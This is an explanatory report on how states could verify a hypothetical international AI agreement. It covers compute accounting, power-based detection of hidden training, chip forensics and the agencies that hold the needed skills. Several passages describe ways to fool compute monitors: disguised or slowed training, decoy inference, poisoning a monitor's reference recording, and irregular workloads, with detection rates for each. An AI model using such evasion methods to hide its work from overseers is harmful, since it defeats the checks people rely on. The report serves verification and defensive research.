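# Who could verify an international AI agreement, and where states would find the experts

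## What an AI agreement would need checked, and who could check it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. States have verified arms control agreements for decades by photographing missile sites from orbit, listening for nuclear tests with seismometers and sending inspectors into chemical plants. More recently, researchers have asked whether states could verify limits on advanced AI in a similar way. Much of their work concerns devices and cryptography, but people would still have to measure how much computation a data centre performed, tell a genuine chip from an altered one and find out what an AI model can do. They would have to do this well enough that a rival government would believe their findings.

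No AI agreement with verification exists. The closest the two leading AI powers have come is a set of understandings about talking to each other. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Public statements did not specify who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Most recently, at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump,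 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In September, 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, but the United States and China did not join them, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)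 reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent oversight. Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced so far includes a declaration, a threshold or an inspector, so any claim about what a treaty would need depends on terms that nobody has written yet.

### A reference case

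The reference case is a hypothetical agreement between two or more states to declare every training run above a fixed number of operations and let the others monitor it. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data. An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers with fractional parts. The negotiators would have to set the number of operations. For scale, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

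Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines nearly the same bargain for the United States and China. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories, and request site access, under agreed restrictions, when it found a discrepancy. The bargain is weaker than a cap on what AI may do, because both sides keep building and each gets warning of what the other is building. It appeals only to states that value such warning. A leader who believes a short head start will become permanent has little reason to sign. Daley assumes that the two countries share an interest in avoiding surprise, but does not claim to have shown it.

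Checking the reference case comes down to three questions, each with its own skill:

1. How much computation did the chips do, and for what? (compute accounting)
2. Are the declared chips what their owner says they are, and are there any others? (chip forensics, with help from intelligence and trade records)
3. What can the resulting model do? (model auditing)

Compute is the processing capacity that trains or runs AI models. Verifiers could estimate how much was used from the chips' own logs, the traffic between chips or the electricity entering the building. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate energy reading would give a rough count of operations, though perhaps one that catches only large violations. Operations are easy to calculate from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but a cheat would falsify those inputs. It is harder to establish what the compute was used for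 than how much was used. A data centre that ran hard for three months may have trained one very large model or answered questions for millions of customers, and a monthly electricity total would not show which.

Logs are reliable only if the chips that write them are. Chip forensics examines a chip's physical structure, electrical behaviour and firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) to establish what the chip is and whether anyone has altered it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists, among other unsolved problems, how to scan a chip's physical layout and confirm that it matches the design on file. Laboratory work on the chips in one building can't reveal a second building, so states would check completeness using customs records, visits to chip factories and infrared satellite images that might pick up the heat of a hidden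 site. Wasil and colleagues also list likely evasions: older chips, home-made chips, shell companies, and data centres underground or inside power stations.

A count of operations is also a poor measure of a model's abilities. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that better algorithms may rapidly raise what a given amount of compute can produce, so a threshold that caught every worrying model one year could miss some the next. Model auditing means testing a model, and examining how its developer built it, to check claims about its abilities, behaviour or safeguards. A minimal version of the reference case could omit auditing, because the parties promise only to declare their runs and admit monitors. But the agreement is meant to prevent surprise, and a government that knows how many operations its rival used still does not know what the resulting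 model can do. Auditors would also depend on the compute accountants for evidence that the model they are testing came from the declared run and is not a less dangerous substitute.

The comparison with older treaties is weakest on this third question. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use. A chemical inspector can therefore check whether the substance is present. But the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Some earlier inspection procedures never called for that kind of judgement.

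Two large studies from 2025 reached compatible conclusions about how much of this anyone could do now. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, asked how rival states could oversee AI work on thousands of high-end chips without exposing each other's models, data and code. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to work without the others. One uses security features inside the chips, two use external devices (taps on the network between chips, and sensors for things such as power draw), and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. States will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

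Harack and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify at all. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss. They rate rules on data-centre computation, which include the reference case, as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the family closest to the Shenzhen understanding, their rating of verifiability rises only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. They based these ratings on analysis of designs, many of which nobody has yet built or attacked, and the five years count from the start of the serious effort.

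### Four places where the experts could sit

Earlier treaties have put their experts in four kinds of institution, and an AI agreement could use any mixture of them.

The national authority is the office in each state that collects declarations, hosts inspectors and deals with the treaty organisation. Every member of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention must have one. In the reference case it would take reports from AI developers and cloud companies, decide which runs cross the threshold and send the declarations on. Its officials would need to understand developers' compute accounts to notice errors in them.

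National technical means are a state's own tools for watching other states without their help, such as satellites and seismic arrays. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and reports from insiders as equivalents for AI. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to show the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but little about what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues note that third parties also find intelligence findings hard to verify, so a state may be quite sure that another is cheating but have no evidence it can show in public.

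An inspectorate is the staff of a treaty organisation who inspect sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 100 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Inspectors under an AI agreement might visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Wasil and colleagues imagine them interviewing staff, auditing documents and perhaps reviewing code at these sites.

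Some evidence needs more equipment than an inspector can carry. The OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories, national laboratories that have qualified to analyse them. A similar laboratory for AI might take apart a chip that inspectors had picked at random, or rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the declared result. Harack and colleagues propose a related facility, a data centre that the parties have verified together and that can run such checks without revealing the secret information they use. No laboratory has been designated for AI, because no treaty exists under which to designate one.

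### Who did the inspecting under earlier treaties

Past treaties are some guide to how states divide this work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted inspectors into three models, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In the party-on-party model, states inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation, as the chemical weapons ban created the OPCW. In the delegated model, the parties use an existing body's inspectors, as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the IAEA.

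Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors, meaning those from a new or existing organisation, 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share was 47.4%. The paper's explanation is that two states can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and an accused state cannot so easily dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors. However, all ten clauses promising not to interfere with national technical means were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. A multilateral treaty that protected each member's right to watch the others' power grids and chip shipments would be new.

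The counts are small. If every mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, the only split of the 99 that fits the percentages is 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms with institutional inspectors and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. Several mechanisms often belong to the same treaty, so they are hardly independent observations. The tally records what negotiators agreed to, not how well it worked, and covers only treaties that states concluded. The paper, produced for a two-day research event in April 2026, sets aside whether an AI treaty is politically achievable and concludes that a multilateral one would need its own inspectorate. That may well be right, but it rests more on the paper's argument about coordination than on the data, in which slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. For a treaty between only the United States and China, the record points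 firmly towards each side sending its own inspectors.

### Why a state needs experts of its own

Even if an international body did all this checking, a state would still have to make its own declarations, and if a company in its territory under-reported a run, the state would be the one in breach. To find the error before foreign inspectors do, the state would need people who can read the company's records as well as the inspectors can.

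Hosting takes at least as much skill. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. In a data centre, the host has to decide what a visitor may see, and a specialist may learn a good deal about how a model works from a power trace or traffic log that looks harmless to an official. Daley adds that better AI analysis makes this problem worse, because a tool that finds more evidence of cheating in a set of records also finds more secrets. An escort who knows less than the visitor will either reveal too much or refuse too much, and refusing makes the host look guilty.

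An international inspectorate with experts from only two or three countries would struggle to look neutral to other states. States that want a say in how inspections run would need experts to second to it. AI companies compete for the same people and pay far more.

Finally, governments have to decide what the evidence means. If an inspectorate reports that a site used 8% more power than its declared work explains, governments must judge whether the cause is a faulty meter or a hidden training run, and whether to accuse another state over it. A government without experts has to take an ally's word. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections, which one party requests when it suspects another, if the suspect has a powerful patron. A government that has only weak evidence and cannot assess it for itself has one more reason to keep quiet.

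The United States and the Soviet Union faced this kind of question in early 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some doubtful events, and every visit was also a chance to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. As Daley tells it, both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than seismologists' findings. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

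## Counting computation and the agencies that could do it

Compute accounting resembles a stock audit. The verifier counts the goods, reads the owner's record of what became of them, and looks for outside evidence that the record is false. For AI chips the work has five steps:

1. Inventory: count the AI chips at every declared site and note their type.
2. Records: collect the operator's log of what each chip did and when.
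3. Estimate: turn the chips, their speed and their hours into a total number of operations.
4. Cross-check: compare that total with the site's electricity use, cooling and network traffic.
5. Search: look for chips and sites that nobody declared.

The inventory needs little technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could begin at once by counting chips in data centres and installing cameras to make sure none leave. For the search, inspectors would follow chips from the factory rather than hunt for secret buildings, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow and a developer may be able to split one large run among many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The records, the estimate and the cross-check are harder, because each depends on something the operator knows better than the verifier does.

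### From chips to operations

The estimate rests on one formula:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

The peak rate is how many operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chip achieves in practice.

A run of 10^27 operations would be about a hundred times the size of the largest runs of 2024. A chip with a peak rate of 2.5×10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40% performs 10^15 operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to 8.64×10^21 operations per chip, so the run would need about 116,000 chips.

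The peak rate in this example is realistic. NVIDIA's specifications list about 2.5×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers for each Blackwell processor in its GB200 servers. The headline figure is twice that because it applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers. The same processor runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 58,000 of them could finish the run at the same utilisation. Negotiators would have to specify which number format a declaration refers to, or a developer could halve its apparent capacity by quoting the 16-bit rate.

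Utilisation is easier to lie about, because nobody can see it by walking round the building. If the operator declares the chips and dates correctly but reports 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the formula gives 7.5×10^26 operations, a quarter less than the true figure.

A verifier who knows the model's size and how much data it was trained on can also estimate the total from those figures. Researchers usually estimate the operations needed to train a standard language model as six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 83 trillion tokens needs about 10^27 operations. If the chips could have done much more than that in the time, the operator needs to explain the difference.

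There may be an honest explanation. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and calculate them again when they need them. Recalculating all of them raises the multiplier from six to eight, so the chips perform a third more operations than the model required. An operator could also falsely claim to have repeated this work and use the spare quarter of its computation for a hidden model. Baker and colleagues say that compute accounting has to deal with duplicated operations, and they outline some options. An agreement would at least need to state whether repeated operations count towards the threshold.

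### Checking the operator's account

A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks an interval at random, loads the snapshot saved at its start, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next snapshot. The two should match, apart from small differences that arise when chips add numbers in a different order.

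Sampling works well for the verifier only if the fraud is large. When a share *f* of the intervals is false and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Thirty samples catch a record that is 10% false 96% of the time, but a record that is 1% false only 26% of the time. Repeating intervals also takes a lot of computation. If the developer divides the run of 10^27 operations into 10,000 intervals of about 14 minutes, repeating thirty of them takes 3×10^24 operations, or roughly 1,160 of the same chips running for a month.

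Those chips would have to be somewhere both sides trust, since the verifier would handle the developer's model and data. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Baker and colleagues write that nobody has good tests for code and data that a cheat has designed to pass a partial re-run.

Repeating samples also proves only that the declared work took place. An operator can keep an honest record of one run and train another model without declaring it. To rule that out, the verifier has to add up all the declared work and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Even a 5% error on the example run leaves 5×10^25 operations unexplained, about five times the figure Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024.

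Electricity use gives the verifier a total that does not come from the operator's software. If each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts, the example run needs about 230 megawatts and uses about 560 gigawatt-hours. Any grid company would notice a customer of that size. But a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal of power, so electricity use does not closely track utilisation, and checking the bill might not expose a false utilisation figure of 30%. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to calculate, from a workload and a cluster's specifications, the best achievable utilisation and the power trace that should go with it.

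### Telling training from inference

Under the reference case, nobody would have to declare inference, which is the everyday use of a finished model. The verifier therefore needs a way to tell inference from training without reading the operator's code or data.

Training and inference do differ physically. In each step of training, the chips run data forwards through the model, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. Inference needs only the forward part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, objected that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. It also pointed out that climate simulations and financial models can draw power in much the same way as training does. Three studies since September have begun to provide false-alarm rates.

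For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a high-end AI chip, and recorded 930 five-second traces. The chip ran 17 openly available language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI tasks. A classifier first separated AI work from other work, then training from inference. On models kept out of its training data, it was right 97% of the time, whereas guessing "training" every time would have scored 55%. The parameter update is the clearest sign of training, probably because memory speed limits the chip at that point and its power draw goes quiet.

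Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to fool the classifier with 680 recordings of disguised training. They slowed the training down, cut the updates into small pieces, or mixed real training with decoy inference. After learning from the other disguises, the classifier caught each of these at least 99% of the time. It caught a fourth disguise only 48–88% of the time. This one mixed decoy inference with low-rank adaptation, a kind of training that changes only a small set of added parameters. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat would need more time or more chips.

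These are good results for one chip. But the largest model had 21 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the inference recordings were made only while models processed prompts, not while they generated answers. The non-AI tasks were short routines such as sorting numbers, so the study does little to resolve the worry about climate simulations. The probe also has to be inside the building, probably with someone from the regulator on site. The chip's own sensors would be more convenient, but they report through software the operator controls, so the operator could replay earlier readings.

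A classifier of this kind has to be trained on examples of cheating, and a clever operator will try a method that isn't among them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the operator declare the permitted work. The verifier records what that work looks like on the operator's own chip, and the monitor raises an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

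One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if all 116,000 chips in the example run behaved that way, they would produce about 13,000 false alarms an hour. A large hidden run would set off thousands of probes together, so a verifier might safely ignore isolated alarms. An experiment on a single chip can't test whether that would work.

Kimpson's method has a more worrying weakness in the reference recording. If the operator trains something while the verifier is recording permitted work, the monitor accepts training as normal. In one test, adding a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of the recording used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no false alarms that might have warned the verifier. Checking it with known training didn't reveal the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99%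 of that training. An inspector would have to supervise the recording and know what to look for.

Perhaps no state will accept probes on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a verifier could learn from one meter on the power supply to a whole building. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, pause to exchange results and calculate again, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. The researchers adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone that drifts in pitch, and it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

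They also tried eight ways of hiding training from the tracker, and only one worked. Wildly varying the amount of work in each step concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the tracker still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, which would be a strong deterrent if it held for large models. However, all of the power data came from a simulation, and the tracker detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so any other work with a similar rhythm will also set it off.

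Some proposals avoid classification by making training physically difficult. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that serve users. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to the outside, which could carry text but not the data needed for training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the same difference but limits the claim to the algorithms of 2025, and developers are working on training methods that need less communication between chips.

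If states trust none of this, they could let each other see everything their chips are running. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Almost anyone can verify that a chip has no power. But the owner loses all the income the chip would have earned, and a government that is unsure of its monitors would accept that loss only if it were very frightened of AI.

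### Agencies that hold part of the skill

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has taken on something close to compute accounting. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule is meant to stop these companies from renting chips abroad that they may not import, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

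Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The chip in the worked example has 2,500 × 16, or 40,000, units, so about 300 of them reach the threshold. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, 300 chips would perform around 2.6×10^24 operations, less than 0.3% of the example run.

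So the rule requires officials to measure the capacity that a customer can reach, which they can do from an inventory and a contract, without establishing utilisation or counting operations. Two other parts of the rule require more work. Chips in separate buildings count together if the data centres are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance work and copy data as one system, and somebody has to examine the network to decide that. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its visitors. An official who doubts a claim to this exemption will need to find out what the chips are doing, which is the classification problem again.

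For now BIS leaves most of the measuring to companies. Data centres, chip factories and exporters have to investigate their own customers, and data centres that already serve the customers in question have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. An earlier rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, similarly had outside laboratories review every shipment of certain chips bound for China. BIS does have a division for AI, computers and telecommunications, whose director takes technical questions about the new rule. But *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. That may reflect politics more than a lack of skill at BIS. Either way, the agency's experience is in licences, ownership and shipments, so it is well suited to the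 inventory but poorly suited to the cross-check.

The US Energy Department's national laboratories are better placed for the cross-check. Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs Frontier, a supercomputer with more than 37,000 graphics processors, and its staff schedule jobs, log usage and monitor power. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced a detailed estimate that American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. These people can judge whether a utilisation figure for a large machine is honest. However, the laboratories are research bodies and cannot demand a private company's logs.

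The Energy Information Administration, the department's statistical arm, can require companies to answer its surveys and already collects figures from power plants and utilities nationwide, but this power can be fragile. Early in 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners, whose facilities look much like data centres to a utility, to report their electricity use. The miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Its statisticians could have done the work, but the agency had used an emergency procedure to start the survey, and the industry was ready to fight it.

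In the European Union, developers do have to report operations. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training. Its technical documents, which the Commission's AI Office can request, must give the training compute, training time and energy used. The Commission's guidelines for developers describe nearly the same formula as the one above and accept an estimate within about 30% of the true figure. The false utilisation rate in the example would hide roughly that much. This tolerance is reasonable for deciding whether a model is large enough to need extra care, but a rival state would want a tighter one. The Act also leaves out systems built only for military or national security purposes, which a rival would most want to know about.

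The Commission has its own scientists in the Joint Research Centre, who run a voluntary code on energy efficiency in data centres. Separate EU rules require every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report its energy use each year. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts powers only about 250 chips, so the database ought to include any building that matters to an AI agreement. Annual totals are too coarse to show a training run, which might last three months, but the database would give an inspector a list of addresses and energy figures to compare with each operator's declaration.

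China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology treats computing power as a national resource and plans its growth. In 2023 it set a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025 (one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). The ministry's research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), surveys the industry and publishes estimates of the national total. China is therefore one of the few countries with officials and engineers who are used to counting compute nationwide. Like BIS, they count capacity rather than use. The ministry is also partly responsible for promoting the industry it would be measuring, so a foreign government would be unlikely to accept its totals without checking them.

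Image analysts are the experts for finding and assessing undeclared sites. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the much smaller EU Satellite Centre in Spain both interpret satellite pictures for governments. A large data centre needs a substation, cooling equipment and months of construction, and analysts who have spent their careers studying missile bases can learn to recognise these. They can estimate how much heat a building can shed, and so roughly how many chips it could hold, but satellite pictures cannot show whether the chips are there or what they are calculating.

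Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, does similar work in public. It estimates the size of large data centres from commercial satellite images and building permits, and keeps a widely used database of the number of operations used to train well-known models. No government agency publishes anything as complete. Epoch has no right to demand records, so when a developer stops disclosing its figures, the group has to infer them. Its staff practise the estimating part of compute accounting every day, but the companies they study have no particular reason to deceive them.

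### Do operations still track capability?

Counting operations makes sense only if the count is related to what a model can do. Unusual data from OpenAI allow a partial test. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's internal record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Pachocki wants developers to adopt it as a shared yardstick for safety standards.

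METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, analysed results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The slow period already complicates regulation based on counting pretraining operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although nearly three years separate them and the later model is far more capable. Most of the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. An agreement that counted only pretraining would have missed that progress. Counting every stage of training would have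 caught more of it, but reasoning at length also takes place during inference, which the reference case does not cover.

The fast period is harder to interpret because METR's chart plots loss against date, not operations. If OpenAI simply used much more compute in 2026, an operations count would have given fair warning. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues something similar in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. On that account, a declaration would have shown the part of the drop that came from compute but not the part that came from research.

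Evidence from another company suggests a larger role for efficiency. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

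Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that two broader indices of capability had stayed on trend when loss did not. Its tentative explanation was that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Mowshowitz adds that loss covers only pretraining and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. A treaty based on loss would also need a test text that no party had trained on, and someone trustworthy to keep it secret.

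How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses Epoch AI's figures to track the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score, and estimates that this falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Patel and Han's experiment covers small-scale pretraining and fairly easy tests, while the higher estimate covers everything developers do to reach a level someone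 else has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

Under the lower estimate, about 62,000 chips could do after a year what took 116,000 in the example run. Under the higher one, between 2,000 and 7,000 could, few enough to fit in a single unremarkable building. A government could still use a count of operations to judge how large its rival's declared effort was and whether it was growing. But the count could become a poor guide to which runs are worth declaring unless the parties revised the threshold at least once a year.

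### What is missing

The most obvious gap is in data. To trust a meter on the outside of a building, verifiers need recordings from a real cluster of thousands of chips, made while someone deliberately hides training among other work. Frontier developers and cloud companies could make these recordings at any time. Among the public bodies described here, the Energy Department's laboratories have the best chance of making them on their own machines, although a scientific supercomputer will not behave exactly like a commercial AI cluster.

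BIS, the EU and the Energy Information Administration can all make companies report figures, but their rules do not require a data centre to accept a government-controlled power meter. Without one, an agency has little evidence against a false utilisation rate except its engineers' opinion that the figure looks low. The people best able to form that opinion mostly work for the developers and chip makers whose declarations they would be judging.

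Specialists in power monitoring are even scarcer. The three recent studies have only five authors in total, two of whom also worked on Baker and colleagues' report, and both sets of real recordings came from chips hosted by one company, Amodo Design. The underlying skill is much more common. The method for following a wandering signal came from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, so an agency that wanted more people for this work could start by recruiting in those fields.

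## Examining chips and the laboratories that could do it

Someone has to confirm that chips are labelled correctly before anyone can use a chip count to calculate total operations. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced AI technology to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Fortune (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that, to hide the loss after the real servers had gone, one defendant and a helper used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, put them on dummy servers and repackaged the dummies for inspection. The same dummies allegedly fooled US Commerce Department auditors later.

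An inspector who wants more than a sticker can ask four questions about a chip:

1. Is it the model that the owner declared?
2. Is it the same unit that inspectors saw last time?
3. Has anyone altered its circuitry?
4. Is it running the approved firmware?

Inspectors cannot answer all four questions with a single method. The methods also differ in whether they destroy the chip and how much help inspectors need from the chipmaker.

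| Method | What it helps to establish | Destroys the chip? | What the maker has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and seals | Same unit | No | A list of serial numbers |
| Physical fingerprint | Same unit | No | For some kinds, access to the chip's memory at start-up |
| X-ray of the package | Declared model | No | Nothing, if inspectors have a genuine chip to compare |
| Removing layers and imaging them with an electron microscope | Declared model, unaltered circuitry | Yes | The design file |
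| Power and electromagnetic measurements | Unaltered circuitry | No | Nothing, if inspectors have chips they know to be clean |
| Signed firmware report | Approved firmware, same unit | No | Certificates and a list of approved versions |

### Model and unit

To check a chip's model, inspectors can X-ray the package and compare the size and position of the processor and memory with those in a genuine chip. They can also time the chip on a standard workload, but an owner who wants to under-declare the chip's capacity could program it to run slowly during the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could settle a dispute about speed by taking a chip apart and working out how many operations its circuits can perform per clock cycle.

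Inspectors who return a year later also need a way to recognise the same unit. A seal on a server case shows whether anyone has opened the case, but inspectors have to check the contents before they apply the seal. A chip's physical fingerprint is harder to move to another chip than a sticker, because it comes from tiny random variations in manufacturing. For example, when a chip's memory powers up, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on minute differences between its transistors. Inspectors record this pattern on the first visit and compare it with a new reading on the next. Two readings of the same chip typically differ in fewer than one bit in ten, while readings of two different chips differ in about half their bits.

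A chip can also identify itself by signing messages with a private key, which is a secret number. Inspectors would be able to check this remotely, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

### Altered circuitry

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It might disable a security check or make the chip under-report its work. Chip designers build most of a processor's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. An attacker at the factory can replace a blank filler cell with a working cell, or one working cell with another, without changing anything else.

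To find such changes, a laboratory mills and etches away the silicon from the back of the chip until it reaches the lowest layer, where the cells are. It photographs this layer with an electron microscope. Software then compares every cell with the design file that the designer sent to the factory. The most useful landmarks are vias, tiny metal connections that appear as bright dots.

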